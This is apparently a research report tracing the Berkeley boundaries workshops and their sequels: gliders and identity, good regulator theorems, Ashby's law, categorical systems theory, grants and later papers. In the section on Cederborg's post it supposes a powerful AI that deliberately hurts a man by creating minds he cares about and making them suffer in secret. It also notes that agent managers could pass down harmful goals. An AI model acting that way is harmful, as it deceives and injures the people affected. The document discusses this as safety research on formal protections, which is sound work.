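The other is that no function can take the state of the whole grid and return the state of the glider. Biehl's example has two gliders, and the grid below is one way to draw it, with a square for each live cell:

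```
· ■ · · · · ·
· · ■ · · · ·
■ ■ ■ · · · ·
· · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ·
· · · · ■ · ■
· · · · · ■ ■
· · · · · ■ ·
```

Both gliders are travelling towards the bottom right at the same speed, so they never meet. In seventeen steps, the upper one will have the position and shape that the lower one has now. The first sixteen steps are four full cycles, which move it four cells along the diagonal, and the last step changes its shape.

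Suppose somebody wants to follow a glider that starts at the top left. If they begin with this grid, their glider is the upper one. If they began seventeen steps ago, with a second glider following the first, they now see the same grid, but their glider is the lower one and has a different shape. A function must give the same answer for the same grid, so it will be wrong in one of these cases.

Inspecting only a fixed patch of the grid would not be enough to follow a glider. It is easy to test whether a glider occupies a particular patch of 22 cells, made up of its five live cells and the 17 dead cells that touch them, but the glider soon leaves that patch. A function could also list every glider on the grid, which would be useful for counting them, but the list would not identify the one that somebody had been following.

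Demski's grasshopper raised a similar difficulty for Markov blankets, partly because nobody knew in advance which way it would hop. The glider's path is completely predictable but the difficulty remains, so better forecasting would not remove it.

### Why people and AI systems have the same problem

Biehl argues that living things and AI systems resemble gliders in the ways that cause trouble. They exist for only part of the universe's history. They can move, grow, break or die, and some can be copied. They also partly maintain themselves, organisms through metabolism and computers through error correction. A data centre might run two copies of one program, with one copy seventeen steps ahead of the other. A complete record of the machines' memory at one moment would not show which copy somebody had started an hour ago.

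Biehl hopes that a formal account of gliders would support safety proofs. This is plausible for questions about identity and survival, although no known pattern has all these features at once. It is less plausible for questions about consent, because a glider makes no decisions that anyone could respect or override.

Biehl suggests letting the connections between systems change over time, which categorical systems theory can already describe. This might handle movement, because the glider's machine could disconnect from the cells behind it and connect to those ahead. Biehl says systems that appear, disappear, grow or replicate need further research.

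Another possibility is to work with whole histories instead of single moments. Brendan Fong, who was in Berkeley, had earlier developed a theory of parts and wholes with David Jaz Myers and David Spivak. *Behavioral Mereology* introduces the theory by asking what people, corporations, cells and gliders have in common. The theory identifies a system with the set of all its possible behaviours, which can be entire histories. Something is a part of the system if every behaviour of the whole fixes a behaviour of the part, and every behaviour of the part arises in this way.

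In their example, the behaviour of a whole rabbit determines what its heart does, but you can't tell from a racing heart whether the rabbit is frightened or running. Two behaviours of different parts are *compatible* if the rabbit can do both at once, and one *ensures* the other if the rabbit cannot do the first without the second. Sitting still is compatible with a racing heart, while hard running ensures one. Smithe and Gavranović propose that a self-maintaining thing is a part that ensures its own compatibility with its environment.

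A whole history would solve the seventeen-step problem, because anyone who knew which glider to follow at the start could trace it step by step. But the theory requires every history of the grid to fix some behaviour of the part, including histories in which the glider never forms, so "not existing" would have to count as one of the glider's behaviours. Smithe and Gavranović illustrate a related limit with a baby rabbit, whose behaviour is part of its mother's before birth but not afterwards.

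### Whether a regulator must be a model

A glider keeps its form only as long as nothing hits it, whereas a regulator is a system that can hold something steady despite disturbances. Virgo's talk was about the best-known theorem on what a regulator must contain, which Conant and Ashby (1970) stated in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the claim were true in the ordinary sense of "model", anything that kept itself going would contain a model of its surroundings, and researchers could find agents by looking for such models.

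Conant and Ashby illustrate regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light, and regulation succeeds if the shot hits the bird whatever the disturbance. For the theorem, they instead measure success by how predictable the outcome is. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which is their average uncertainty in bits.

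An invented example shows how the proof works. A house has cold weather on half the days and hot weather on the other half. Its regulator has a gas heater, an electric heater that works equally well, and a cooler. If it heats on cold days and cools on hot ones, the house is always comfortable and the entropy is zero. If it leaves the heating off on half of the cold days, the house is comfortable on 75% of days and cold on 25%, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

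The regulator can always lower the entropy in such a case by choosing the action with the more common outcome more often. A best regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes on the same kind of day. It may still alternate between the gas heater and the electric one, because the outcome is the same. Conant and Ashby simplify it by picking one of these actions and always using it. The result is a function h from the system's events to the regulator's actions:

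action = h(event)

In the house, h might assign the gas heater to cold days and the cooler to hot days. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a function a model of the system. They conclude that anyone designing a regulator must make a model of the system, and that to be successful and efficient, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

The theorem is correct but much weaker than its title, because it covers only the simplest of the best regulators and not every good one. A regulator that tosses a coin each cold day to choose between the two heaters does just as well, but its actions are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex".

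The word "model" is a bigger problem. The function h may assign the same action to every event. In a deep cellar that stays at the same temperature all year, the best regulator does nothing whatever the weather, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper might have the "most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. A model usually means something that reconstructs the system's variables internally, and the theorem does not require a regulator to do that. Wentworth proposed a condition under which a regulator would have to. If it must pass what it learns through a narrow information bottleneck, storing such a model can be the best use of the limited space.

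Entropy is also an odd measure of success, because it is low whenever the outcome is predictable, even if the outcome is bad. If a broken heater holds a house at exactly 60°C every day, the temperature has as little entropy as it would with a perfect thermostat. A theory meant to protect people would need to specify which outcomes are good, as Conant and Ashby did when they described the hunter.

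Despite these weaknesses, the theorem has been cited over 1,700 times, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, which notes that people still debate whether the original paper proves its claim. Virgo and three colleagues point out that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. Three of the four, Virgo, Biehl and Baltieri, were in Berkeley, and they later proved a theorem that uses a different definition of "model".

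The symbols participants copied from Virgo's talk suggest he was already looking for something better than entropy. He used *forward-closed* sets, which are sets of states that a system never leaves once inside. The regulator succeeds if the house, from a given starting state, stays in comfortable states forever. This criterion does not depend on probabilities, and it requires someone to state explicitly which states count as good.

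### How many disturbances a regulator can handle

One of the groups that formed after the talk worked on a different result of Ashby's, the law of requisite variety, which sets a limit on what any regulator can achieve. Ashby published it in 1956. *Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as a formula, which in words is:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With nine possible disturbances and three responses, at least three different outcomes will remain. A dial with nine positions, numbered 0 to 8, makes this concrete. It starts at 0, and a disturbance turns it forward by anything from 0 to 8 places. The regulator sees how far the dial has turned but can only turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 places. Its best strategy is to turn the dial back to the nearest multiple of three:

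| The disturbance turns the dial to | The regulator turns it back by | The dial ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 or 6 | 0 | 0, 3 or 6 |
| 1, 4 or 7 | 1 | 0, 3 or 6 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | 2 | 0, 3 or 6 |

No strategy can do better. With nine disturbances and only three responses, the regulator must give the same response to at least three disturbances. Turning the dial back by the same amount from three different positions leaves it in three different positions. This assumes that different disturbances followed by the same response always lead to different outcomes. Otherwise, regulation may be easier. A thermostat with only two settings can handle thousands of kinds of weather because most of them call for the same response.

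For this reason, the popular version of the law, that a controller must be as complex as what it controls, is too strong. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025) state in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity* that a system needs at least as much complexity as any set of environmental behaviours that require distinct responses, and that even this does not guarantee success.

The law also gives a reason for having a boundary. If a cover over the dial blocks every disturbance larger than 2, only three remain, and the regulator can always return the dial to 0. Similarly, a cell that lets in only a few substances needs responses only to those few. An intruder who makes a hole in the membrane may do no immediate damage but still expose the cell to more disturbances than it has responses for. Critch's infiltration formula measures the influence that gets through the hole, while Ashby's law concerns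 whether the agent can still cope with it. However, Ashby's law only counts outcomes, so its formula would be the same if one of the dial's three final positions meant death and the other two were harmless.

Apart from Biehl's write-up, the accounts of the workshop do not describe which generalisation the group tried, and it is unclear how far the group got. Several were available. *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1993) notes that variety can be measured with probabilities or by what is possible. The second measure would have suited the participants who had spent the previous day describing gliders by their possible next states.

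Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam later generalised Ashby's law in another direction, apparently without any connection to Berkeley. Complexity depends on how closely one looks, so they describe it as a function of scale and show that a version of the law can hold across many scales. A crowd of a thousand people has a huge number of possible small actions, but it can lift a fallen tree only if many of its members act together. Counting the crowd's responses without regard to scale would make it look much better prepared than it is. Likewise, a body's cells have many separate responses that do not necessarily help the whole animal.

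### What participants meant by "system"

The group that went through the vocabulary of Virgo's talk found that its members meant different things by basic words. One example was a rule Virgo had written as h: E × A → E × A. He meant E and A as sets, with h taking one element from each and returning another pair. According to Libkind's post for Topos Institute, each listener was silently translating this into a different kind of mathematics. David was thinking of polynomial functors, and Kevin of fibrations, which describe families of structures that vary from place to place.

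These translations can change what a system can do. A Moore machine can receive the same inputs in every state. In a polynomial functor, the available inputs depend on the output, so a system that shows closed eyelids might have no visual input. Two people who agree that "the system receives an input" could therefore disagree about whether it can choose to stop receiving one, which matters for a theory of boundaries.

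Libkind found the conversations "fraught and halting" because they were also disguised arguments about what words meant. She considers arguing about definitions the main activity in doing mathematics about things one cares about. But at a workshop on boundaries, she wanted to argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation", and the group was stuck on "system" and "dynamics".

The group proposed to take its definitions from double categorical systems theory, which Myers had presented at the Oxford meeting the month before, according to Topos Institute's *A Retrospective on the Oxford–Topos Meeting* (2024). An **interface** specifies what can pass into and out of a system, much as the shape of a socket determines which plugs fit. A **system** is anything the theory allows to have a given interface. An **interaction** is a plan for connecting several interfaces, which also specifies the single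 interface that the combined system will have. If φ is such a plan and S₁ to Sₙ are systems with matching interfaces, then

Sys(φ)(S₁, …, Sₙ)

is the larger system that results from connecting them. Sys stands for the part of the theory that assigns systems to interfaces and applies the plans.

A room and a thermostat are a simple example. The room's interface takes in heat from a heater and cold air from a window, and gives out a temperature. The thermostat's interface takes in a temperature and controls the heat. The interaction connects the temperature to the thermostat and the heat to the room, so the window is the only remaining connection to the outside. Adding the weather as a third system makes the whole system closed.

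The definitions don't specify what a system contains. Libkind jokingly calls this approach "heretically synthetic" because it describes how systems combine without building them out of anything more basic. The advantage is that Virgo's sets and David's polynomial functors could both fit the same framework. Libkind also suggests more concrete alternatives, such as committing to one style of wiring diagram or to polynomial functors from the start.

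This generality left several ideas in Virgo's talk undefined. Libkind lists state space, forward-closed sets, time, and part of a system. In the example, calling the room comfortable requires a set of states that can be divided into comfortable and uncomfortable ones, even though the room can drift between the two. Saying that the room stays comfortable requires time and forward-closed sets. The group could describe how to connect the thermostat to the room, but could not yet express the claim that the thermostat worked.

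Under Libkind's plan for future workshops, participants could change one of the organisers' definitions only if they could prove the change was necessary. This rule would have saved time in Berkeley but given the organisers a lot of influence over the answer. If they had chosen Moore machines, for instance, they would have excluded an agent that can close its eyes in the sense described above.

### More than one possible future

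The post on nondeterminism is probably by Kevin Arlin, now Kevin Carlson. The Topos Institute's *Kevin Carlson* page lists blog posts only from October 2024 onwards, none of them on nondeterminism, so the solution the post proposed is unclear.

A Moore machine has exactly one next state for each state and input, but a glider described without the cells around it has several possible next states. It may take its next shape, or something may hit it and leave only scattered live cells. One way to represent this is to list every possible next state. A safety proof could then cover the whole list without requiring probability estimates. But a glider's list would always include destruction, so proving that it survives would also require an assumption about its surroundings.

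Adding probabilities distinguishes remote dangers from likely ones, but makes systems harder to combine. Suppose two machines each show heads or tails with equal probability. They match half the time if they use separate coins, and always match if both read the same hidden coin. Each machine's description is the same in both cases, so the descriptions alone do not determine how the pair behaves. If the coins are tossed again at every step, Critch's leakage formulas also give the same result in both cases, because they compare one system's next state with the other's present state, and the match occurs only between states at the same step.

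Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic behaviours in double categorical systems theory*, later worked on this problem in the framework that Libkind's group had chosen, though without mentioning the workshop. Wang gives each system its own named source of nondeterminism:

next state = update(present state, input, source)

When systems combine, the new system keeps all their sources of randomness, and the theory has to specify how these sources relate. Wang thought that assuming one universal source for every model would only hide this question, which would come up again whenever somebody joined two models. In March 2025, a month after releasing the draft, Wang found that some of its technical conditions were too restrictive and began to revise them.

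### Whether anyone defined a boundary violation

Nobody in Berkeley seems to have defined a boundary violation. Libkind's group did not get as far as the term, and Biehl says that a glider's boundary can break but gives no test for when it has. At the end of her post, Libkind compares boundaries to the walls of her home and the rules for a party, and says that she has a protocol for when she allows boundary violations. Critch does not count a crossing that the agent allows as a violation, so the term still needed the kind of agreement Libkind was asking for.

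The choice of mathematics made a definition harder to give. Critch's formulas measure leaks, but a Moore machine has none to measure, because its next state depends only on its present state and its input. The same is true of systems that interact only through their interfaces. Describing a person in either way assumes that all influence arrives through these inputs or interfaces.

One way to bring violations back would be to compare such a description with a more detailed one. Suppose a thief forces the lock of the turnstile. Under the update rule, the turnstile is still locked because nobody has inserted a coin, but in the detailed description it is open. The violation is a step at which the turnstile stops following its rule, which is close to Critch's idea that a system survives as long as its decision rule describes it. But the rule would fail in the same way if the lock had rusted through,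 so a definition of a violation would also have to specify what caused the failure.

Even this would not work for a glider. Like everything else in the Game of Life, a glider can be affected only through neighbouring cells. A collision can destroy a glider but cannot bypass its senses, because a glider has no separate channel of perception.

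## Follow-up meetings and grants in 2024

No third boundaries workshop seems to have followed the one in Berkeley, although Baltieri, Fong and Miyazono had discussed a continuation and Miyazono was looking for money to fund work on the open problems. Some participants met again at other events. Lakin still had about a quarter of his $40,000 grant to give away.

### How Lakin spent the rest of the grant

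Lakin made three payments with the money left over from Berkeley.

| Date in 2024 | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Thomas Cederborg | $3,000 | Work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries | A post on LessWrong |
| 20 July | Manuel Baltieri | $3,000 | Travel from Japan to ILIAD, an alignment conference | None found |
| 9 September | Tushant Jha | $4,100 | A project that Lakin was not sure he could name | None found |

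The three payments add up to roughly what Lakin had planned to pay a single "cook" for a month's work. Baltieri, a researcher in active inference and artificial life, used his travel money to attend an alignment conference, but it is unclear whether he gave a talk there. The workshops were supposed to encourage this sort of contact between fields. Jha's project is even harder to trace because it has no public name.

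Virgo and Biehl discussed some of the issues from Berkeley again on a panel at a later workshop in Kyoto. Miyazono mentioned the panel without naming the workshop, and there is no clear record of what the panellists said.

### Harm that crosses no boundary

Cederborg's post *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024) is the only known research to come out of the three payments. Cederborg thanks Lakin for the money and argues that the kind of membrane discussed at the workshops could leave a person badly exposed.

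In the post's main example, a membrane protects a man called Steve. An AI system can't change what Steve does or experiences, and it can't learn anything from inside his membrane. In Critch's terms, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. The system could still hurt Steve by creating minds that he would care about and making them suffer without telling him. It could choose these minds without looking inside Steve, because somebody who knew him before the system existed could describe them.

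One reply is that those minds would be agents too, so a rule that protected every agent's boundary would forbid hurting them. Cederborg accepts that designers can patch this hole, but argues more broadly that a clever system that wants to hurt Steve will find others that no human would think of. The membrane must therefore prevent the system from wanting to hurt him. To do this, it has to cover the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the system adopts, which Cederborg calls the "Extended Membrane" feature.

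The argument assumes a powerful system that acts on its own and takes its goals from billions of people, under the same rules for each. Steve's membrane therefore can't simply be extended to everything he cares about, because two people may care about the same historical monument and want different things done with it. Giving each person control over the preferences that refer to them creates no such conflict. It also guarantees much less, since a system with no goal of hurting Steve might still ruin a monument he cares about. Cederborg presents this control as necessary but far from sufficient, so its use is to reject designs that clearly lack it.

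Cederborg's test is reasonable, but it is far from Critch's approach. Critch had hoped to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, whereas this test requires someone to look inside the AI system, find the point at which it acquires a preference about Steve, and draw the boundary around that.

Cederborg also criticises two ideas from the workshops' leading theorists. Dalrymple proposed that people negotiating over a powerful AI system should consider only actions that leave nobody worse off than if the system did not exist. Cederborg's counterexample is two people who each believe that heretics must suffer as much as possible and who regard each other as heretics. Both find any system that spares heretics unacceptable, and neither accepts being punished, so no action passes the test. Critch suggested that billions of people could be regarded as having agreed, without ever communicating,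 on a fallback based on boundaries in case bargaining fails. Cederborg objects that the same two people would not agree on any fallback.

The objection is strong against proposals that require everyone's agreement and count every moral preference. Critch could avoid it by ignoring preferences about what happens inside other people's boundaries. But the fallback would then depend on a judgement that such preferences don't count, and two people like these would never accept that judgement.

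A commenter on the post questioned its starting point and preferred not to build autonomous systems of this kind at all. According to Thomas Cederborg's GreaterWrong profile, Cederborg's main interest is which goals an AI system should have. Neither of the next two posts listed there, from September and October 2024, mentions membranes in its title.

### ACT2Infer

The largest known follow-up meeting was ACT2Infer, a workshop on applied category theory and active inference held at the Topos Institute in Berkeley on 18–20 September 2024. Libkind and Spivak organised it with money from Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023. The institute lists ten participants: John Clippinger, Daphne Demekas, Daniel Friedman, Adam Goldstein, Bleu Knight, Maxine Lévesque, Toby Smithe, Alex Zhu and the two organisers.

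Participants spent two and a half days on prepared talks, short talks and small-group discussions, on subjects ranging from toy models of active inference to governance and identity. At the end, each gave a five-minute talk to record what they had taken from the workshop, and Topos put several of the recordings online. This required much less work than the day of writing in Berkeley and ensured that everyone produced something, but five minutes is too short to present a proof.

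Goldstein and Zhu had attended the Austin workshop and Libkind the Berkeley one, so ACT2Infer had personal links to both. But it probably owed more to older contacts between Topos and active inference researchers. In *Compositional Active Inference*, a talk at the 2021 summit on abstractions, Smithe (2021) described training in computational neuroscience and becoming dissatisfied with its mathematics, which did not explain how models fit together or how research groups could stop reinventing each other's concepts. In *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, Spivak (2022) told the Active Inference Institute that active inference offered "a compelling but unusual worldview" and that the two fields could still learn a lot from each other. Smithe and Friedman, who was from that institute, had also written *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* with Albarracin, Pitliya, Friston and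 others.

Topos mentioned neither AI safety nor boundaries in its description of ACT2Infer. The list of participants does not include Lakin, Miyazono, Baltieri, Critch, Demski or Garrabrant. Goldstein and Zhu may have brought up questions from Austin, but otherwise the meeting brought together researchers in active inference and category theory, without the alignment researchers who had started the conversation.

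### Learning from evidence, written with polynomials

The following month, in her talk *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* (2024), Libkind described her main conceptual takeaway as "a polynomial functor account of active inference". The talk's abstract does not give the construction. She had published much of the groundwork in August, before the workshop, in Topos Institute's *A polynomial account of Bayesian update* (2024).

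A polynomial functor, as she uses it, consists of a set of positions and a set of directions for each position. The positions could be questions and the directions their possible answers, or the positions could be states of a game and the directions the legal moves. For a person's eyes, the positions might be "open" and "closed". Open eyes can receive two signals, light or dark. Closed eyes receive only one, which is always the same and so carries no information. In symbols,

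p = y² + y

Each term is a position, and the exponent is the number of directions it has. A position with no directions is written as 1, and a system that reaches it cannot continue.

A map from one polynomial to another sends positions forwards and directions backwards. If positions represent what an agent shows the world and directions represent what it can receive, then outward and inward influence travel separately, as in Critch's definition.

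Libkind's example of learning is a friend who tosses a coin. The coin is either fair or biased so that it always lands heads, and at first she gives the biased coin a probability of 0.1. She represents her uncertainty as a lottery in which each ticket carries a hypothesis and a result. If the coin lands heads, she throws away the tickets marked "tails" and scales up the others until their probabilities add up to 1:

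| Ticket | Before the toss | After seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, heads | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0.45 | Discarded |
| Biased coin, heads | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Biased coin, tails | 0 | Discarded |

This is ordinary Bayesian inference. The polynomial version writes the step as

lott ◁ (y + 1) → (y + 1) ◁ lott

"Lott" stands for a lottery, y + 1 for a choice between continuing and stopping with an error, and ◁ means "followed by". On the left, somebody draws a ticket and then finds out whether it survives. On the right, they first find out whether any tickets survive and, if so, receive a new lottery containing only those. Learning from evidence amounts to swapping the order. In a talk at the end of April, *Probabilistic and Namespace Conditioning in Poly*, Libkind (2024) had called this kind of swap the key insight. She had published her account of the Berkeley workshop a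 few days earlier.

The polynomial formula allows for an error because Bayes' rule can require dividing by zero. This would happen if Libkind were certain that the coin was biased and it landed tails, since no tickets would survive. She calls this "Bayesian hell". The polynomial formula makes the problem part of the system's description, where the usual formula leaves it implicit. She wants to use mathematics to expose assumptions in this way so that people can negotiate over them, much as health officials use diagrams of an epidemic to negotiate over policy.

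The result is a machine whose state is a set of beliefs. It receives a piece of data, then either updates its beliefs or stops. It never acts, so it covers only the perception half of active inference. Libkind's August post ends by sketching how to add the action half. It proposes replacing the simple rule linking hypotheses to data with models of actions, sensory data and how the hidden situation changes. A suitable version of the swap should then produce a machine that also outputs actions. The sketch does not specify how the machine would choose among actions. In active inference, an agent chooses them by minimising expected free energy.

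The main limitation for the boundaries project is that somebody has to specify the interface before the mathematics can start. The error shows only that something happened which the observer had considered impossible, so it is not a reliable sign of a boundary violation. For example, a burglar whom the owner half expected would cause no error.

### Structured active inference

Smithe had been working on a more ambitious combination of the two fields. *Polynomial Life* (2022) used polynomial functors to describe a body's boundary, with sensations arriving at its surface and actions changing its configuration. In June 2024, three months before ACT2Infer, Smithe announced a general framework in *Structured Active Inference*. Smithe, who was then at VERSES, a company with a research lab devoted to active inference, described the framework as work in progress.

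Smithe begins by asking how to describe someone who gets on a bicycle or sets off in a car. Standard active inference has no agreed way to do this because it fixes an agent's possible observations, its possible actions and its Markov blanket.

In Smithe's framework, an agent has two halves. One is a model that predicts how the world will respond to actions. The other is a controller that chooses them. In the simplest case, if S is the set of possible situations, O the observations, A the actions and D(S) the possible beliefs about the situation, the halves consist of four rules:

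| Half of the agent | Rule | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Model | S × A → D(S) | Turning the wheel will probably move the car left |
| Model | S → O | From there, the driver would see the kerb |
| Controller | D(S) × O → D(S) | Seeing the kerb changes where the driver thinks the car is |
| Controller | D(S) × O → A | The driver steers away |

The model and the controller each take the other's outputs as inputs. Once connected, they need no outside input, so the agent can run them together to predict a plan's results before acting. When the agent acts, the real world replaces the model and may behave differently.

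The interface between the halves is a polynomial, which Smithe treats as a generalised Markov blanket. It lets the available actions depend on the situation. In an invented example, the driver's interface might have two positions, "on foot" with the actions *walk* and *get in*, and "driving" with *steer*, *brake* and *get out*. This works if the designer has anticipated both positions. For situations nobody has anticipated, Smithe sketches agents whose actions include changing their own interface or internal structure. This partly captures the changing boundaries that Biehl wanted to describe, although somebody still has to identify the agent that is changing.

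Smithe thinks it would help safety if a computer could check an agent's plans before the agent carries them out, much as a compiler checks a program. With the driver's interface, the check would reject a plan to steer before getting in, but it would accept a plan to get in and steer into a crowd, because each action is available when the plan calls for it. Smithe proposes to exclude such plans by writing goals and constraints as logical statements and letting agents pursue a goal only once its safety has been certified within stated bounds. Smithe cites Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme in this context, but leaves most of the logic for later work. The logic would give Dalrymple a language for stating his safety property, but he would still have to work out what that property is.

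The framework can also join several agents into one. A "manager" receives a high-level action, such as "turn left", and passes a suitable lower-level action to each agent beneath it. It also uses those agents' observations in its predictions. Only the combined interface is visible from outside, as with a tissue whose cells are connected by gap junctions.

Smithe's rule for placing two models side by side multiplies their probabilities, which treats the models as independent. The rule would therefore be wrong about two machines that read the same hidden coin, unless someone models the pair as a single system from the start. Smithe also suggests using managers to pass formal statements of high-level goals down to the agents that carry them out. A manager's instructions arrive through those agents' proper interfaces, so they count as ordinary input even if the agents would have refused them.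 Managers could also pass down harmful goals, and nothing in the framework yet corresponds to the consent that Critch's boundary protocols were meant to describe.

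## What participants published and built in 2025 and 2026

Several workshop participants later published work on agents and their boundaries, and one helped found a company. The workshops are more likely to have led to any of this if the authors met at one, came from different traditions, or credited a workshop.

Baltieri, Biehl and Virgo, who had all been in Berkeley, wrote two papers with the category theorist Matteo Capucci. The first, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), came out in March and connected control theory with theories of belief. The second, by Virgo and colleagues, followed in August with a new good regulator theorem. Jeff Beck, who had been in Austin, worked with Maxwell Ramstead on an algorithm for finding boundaries that move. They tested it on four simulated systems in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for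 Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). Wang took up a question about nondeterminism that a group in Berkeley had also discussed. Adam Goldstein, who had been in Austin, co-founded the AI company Softmax.

| Work | Known workshop participants | Main fields | Credits a workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltieri and colleagues | Baltieri, Biehl, Virgo | Artificial life, active inference, category theory | No |
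| Virgo and colleagues | Baltieri, Biehl, Virgo | Artificial life, active inference, category theory | No |
| Beck and Ramstead | Beck | Active inference | No |
| Wang | None | Category theory | No |
| Softmax | Goldstein | Multi-agent AI | Not established |

None of the four papers has an author from agent foundations. Missing acknowledgements are weak evidence that the workshops had no influence, since people forget where they first heard an idea. But three of the papers thank individual colleagues for feedback or discussions and could have mentioned a workshop there.

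### Beliefs for a controller that ignores its observations

Baltieri had presented the project behind the March paper in Oxford in October 2023, when it was still unfinished. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether two meanings of "model" were formally related. In control theory, a controller models its environment if it behaves like a simplified copy of the environment. In cognitive science, a model often consists of beliefs that change with the evidence.

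The controller's task is to keep a "plant", such as the inside of a house, in a set of target states while the environment disturbs it. The internal model principle assumes that it eventually succeeds from any starting point. After that it has no errors left to correct, and it runs as if it received no input. It then models the environment if some map μ sends the environment's states to the controller's, reaches all of the controller's states, and satisfies

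μ(next(e)) = next(μ(e))

for every state e of the environment. In words, letting the environment take a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and letting the controller take a step.

For example, suppose a house is comfortable if its shutters are open in spring and autumn and closed in summer and winter. A controller that has settled into changing them once a season keeps the house comfortable without sensing anything outside. Here μ maps spring and autumn to "open", and summer and winter to "closed".

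Baltieri and colleagues run this map backwards to get beliefs. The open shutters then stand for the belief that it is spring or autumn. A season later, someone who started with that belief would conclude that it was summer or winter, which is the belief that the closed shutters stand for. The paper proves that every model of this kind can be interpreted in the same way, as a simple form of Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about something that is changing. Here the beliefs are sets of possibilities instead of probabilities.

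The proof also shows how narrow the control theorists' notion is. The controller's observations never affect its beliefs, and no two of its beliefs overlap. A person who saw leaves falling might conclude that it was autumn or winter, but neither position of the shutters represents that belief. The paper also describes one of the principle's standard assumptions as hard to motivate.

### A good regulator theorem without exceptions

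The March paper assumes that the controller can observe the whole plant, which few animals or robots can do. The August paper drops this assumption. Virgo and colleagues represent the agent as a Moore machine. The agent acts, the environment changes state and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent updates its own state.

An observer then picks a *good set* G, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the system never leaves once inside.

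A simple thermostat, made up for this report, satisfies this definition. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads "warm" at 20°C or above and "cool" below that, and the thermostat turns the heater off or on accordingly. The good set contains every state in which the room is between 18°C and 21°C.

| Heater now | Room now | Room next | Sensor | Heater next |
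|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 18°C | 19°C | Cool | On |
| On | 19°C | 20°C | Warm | Off |
| Off | 20°C | 19°C | Cool | On |
| Off | 21°C | 20°C | Warm | Off |

Each row leads to another row in the table, so the four combinations in the first two columns can serve as R. The observer can now read beliefs off the table. If x is the agent's state and y the environment's, the belief ψ in state x is

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

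With the heater on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 18°C or 19°C. With the heater off, it "believes" 20°C or 21°C.

These beliefs also change sensibly. If the room is at 18°C or 19°C and the heater runs for a minute, it will be at 19°C or 20°C. A reading of "warm" then rules out 19°C, leaving 20°C. When the heater goes off, the belief becomes "20°C or 21°C", which is true but vaguer than the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues permit this because an agent may forget what it doesn't need.

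The theorem is that, for a given G and R, an agent is a good regulator exactly when the beliefs obtained from R update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. At least one of the agent's states must also have a belief that is true of some state of the environment. Conant and Ashby proved their version only for the simplest of the best regulators. This one holds for every regulator that fits the definition, including an animal that controls its own temperature. Even then, the model is of the animal's environment.

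The theorem is so general that it also covers trivial cases. A doorstop does its job by existing, so it "has a model", although its single belief never changes. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose model would reflect real knowledge of the case. They think the difference lies in how closely a system is "intertwined" with its environment, but they do not yet have a measure of this. Without such a measure, finding a model does not help identify agents, because everything that stays in a good set has a model.

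The beliefs also depend on the observer's choice of R. The thermostat's middle two rows lead only to each other, so an observer could use only those two. The thermostat would then "know" the temperature exactly, although nothing about it had changed.

For a theory of boundaries, the more important choice is which system to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies, which an observer must decide before applying the theorem. Critch had hoped that observers with no shared values could at least agree on how much leaks across a boundary. Virgo and colleagues doubt that the boundary is an inherent property of a system, though they think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

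They suggest removing the observer by studying every possible division into agent and environment, by scoring the divisions numerically, or by letting the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists. The last option comes close to Critch's idea of a living system that perpetuates itself. But it needs a test for whether the system still exists, and Biehl's glider had shown how hard such a test is to write down.

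### How the regulator papers came about

Virgo's Berkeley lecture was about the original theorem and already used sets that a system never leaves. The new theorem appeared sixteen months later. There is stronger evidence that its origins predate the workshop, though two days of questions from category theorists plausibly helped.

Virgo, Biehl and Simon McGregor published work in 2021 on when an observer can interpret a physical system as a Bayesian reasoner. Biehl and Virgo then extended the idea to agents that act, in a paper in the proceedings of the 2022 International Workshop on Active Inference. Both 2025 papers build directly on this work. Because of this earlier work, the Berkeley workshop had more connections to active inference than its participants' usual conferences suggest.

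It is harder to tell when Baltieri began working with Virgo and Biehl. The March paper's reference list contains no earlier publication by him with either of them, so the collaboration could have begun around the time of the workshop. But all three held positions in Japan and could have met there. Baltieri was also one of the Berkeley organisers and may have invited people he already knew.

The paper cites *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, whom Baltieri had met in Austin. The citation is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the paper, since *Embedded Agency* had been widely read for years. The August paper thanks McGregor and Inman Harvey for discussions. McGregor had helped organise the 2023 meeting in Sapporo between alignment and artificial life researchers, but he had already published a paper with Virgo and Biehl two years earlier.

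Capucci may be the newest member of the group. He worked on categorical systems theory, so the two papers combine the two largest known groups at Berkeley, category theorists and artificial life researchers, but he is not among the workshop's known participants.

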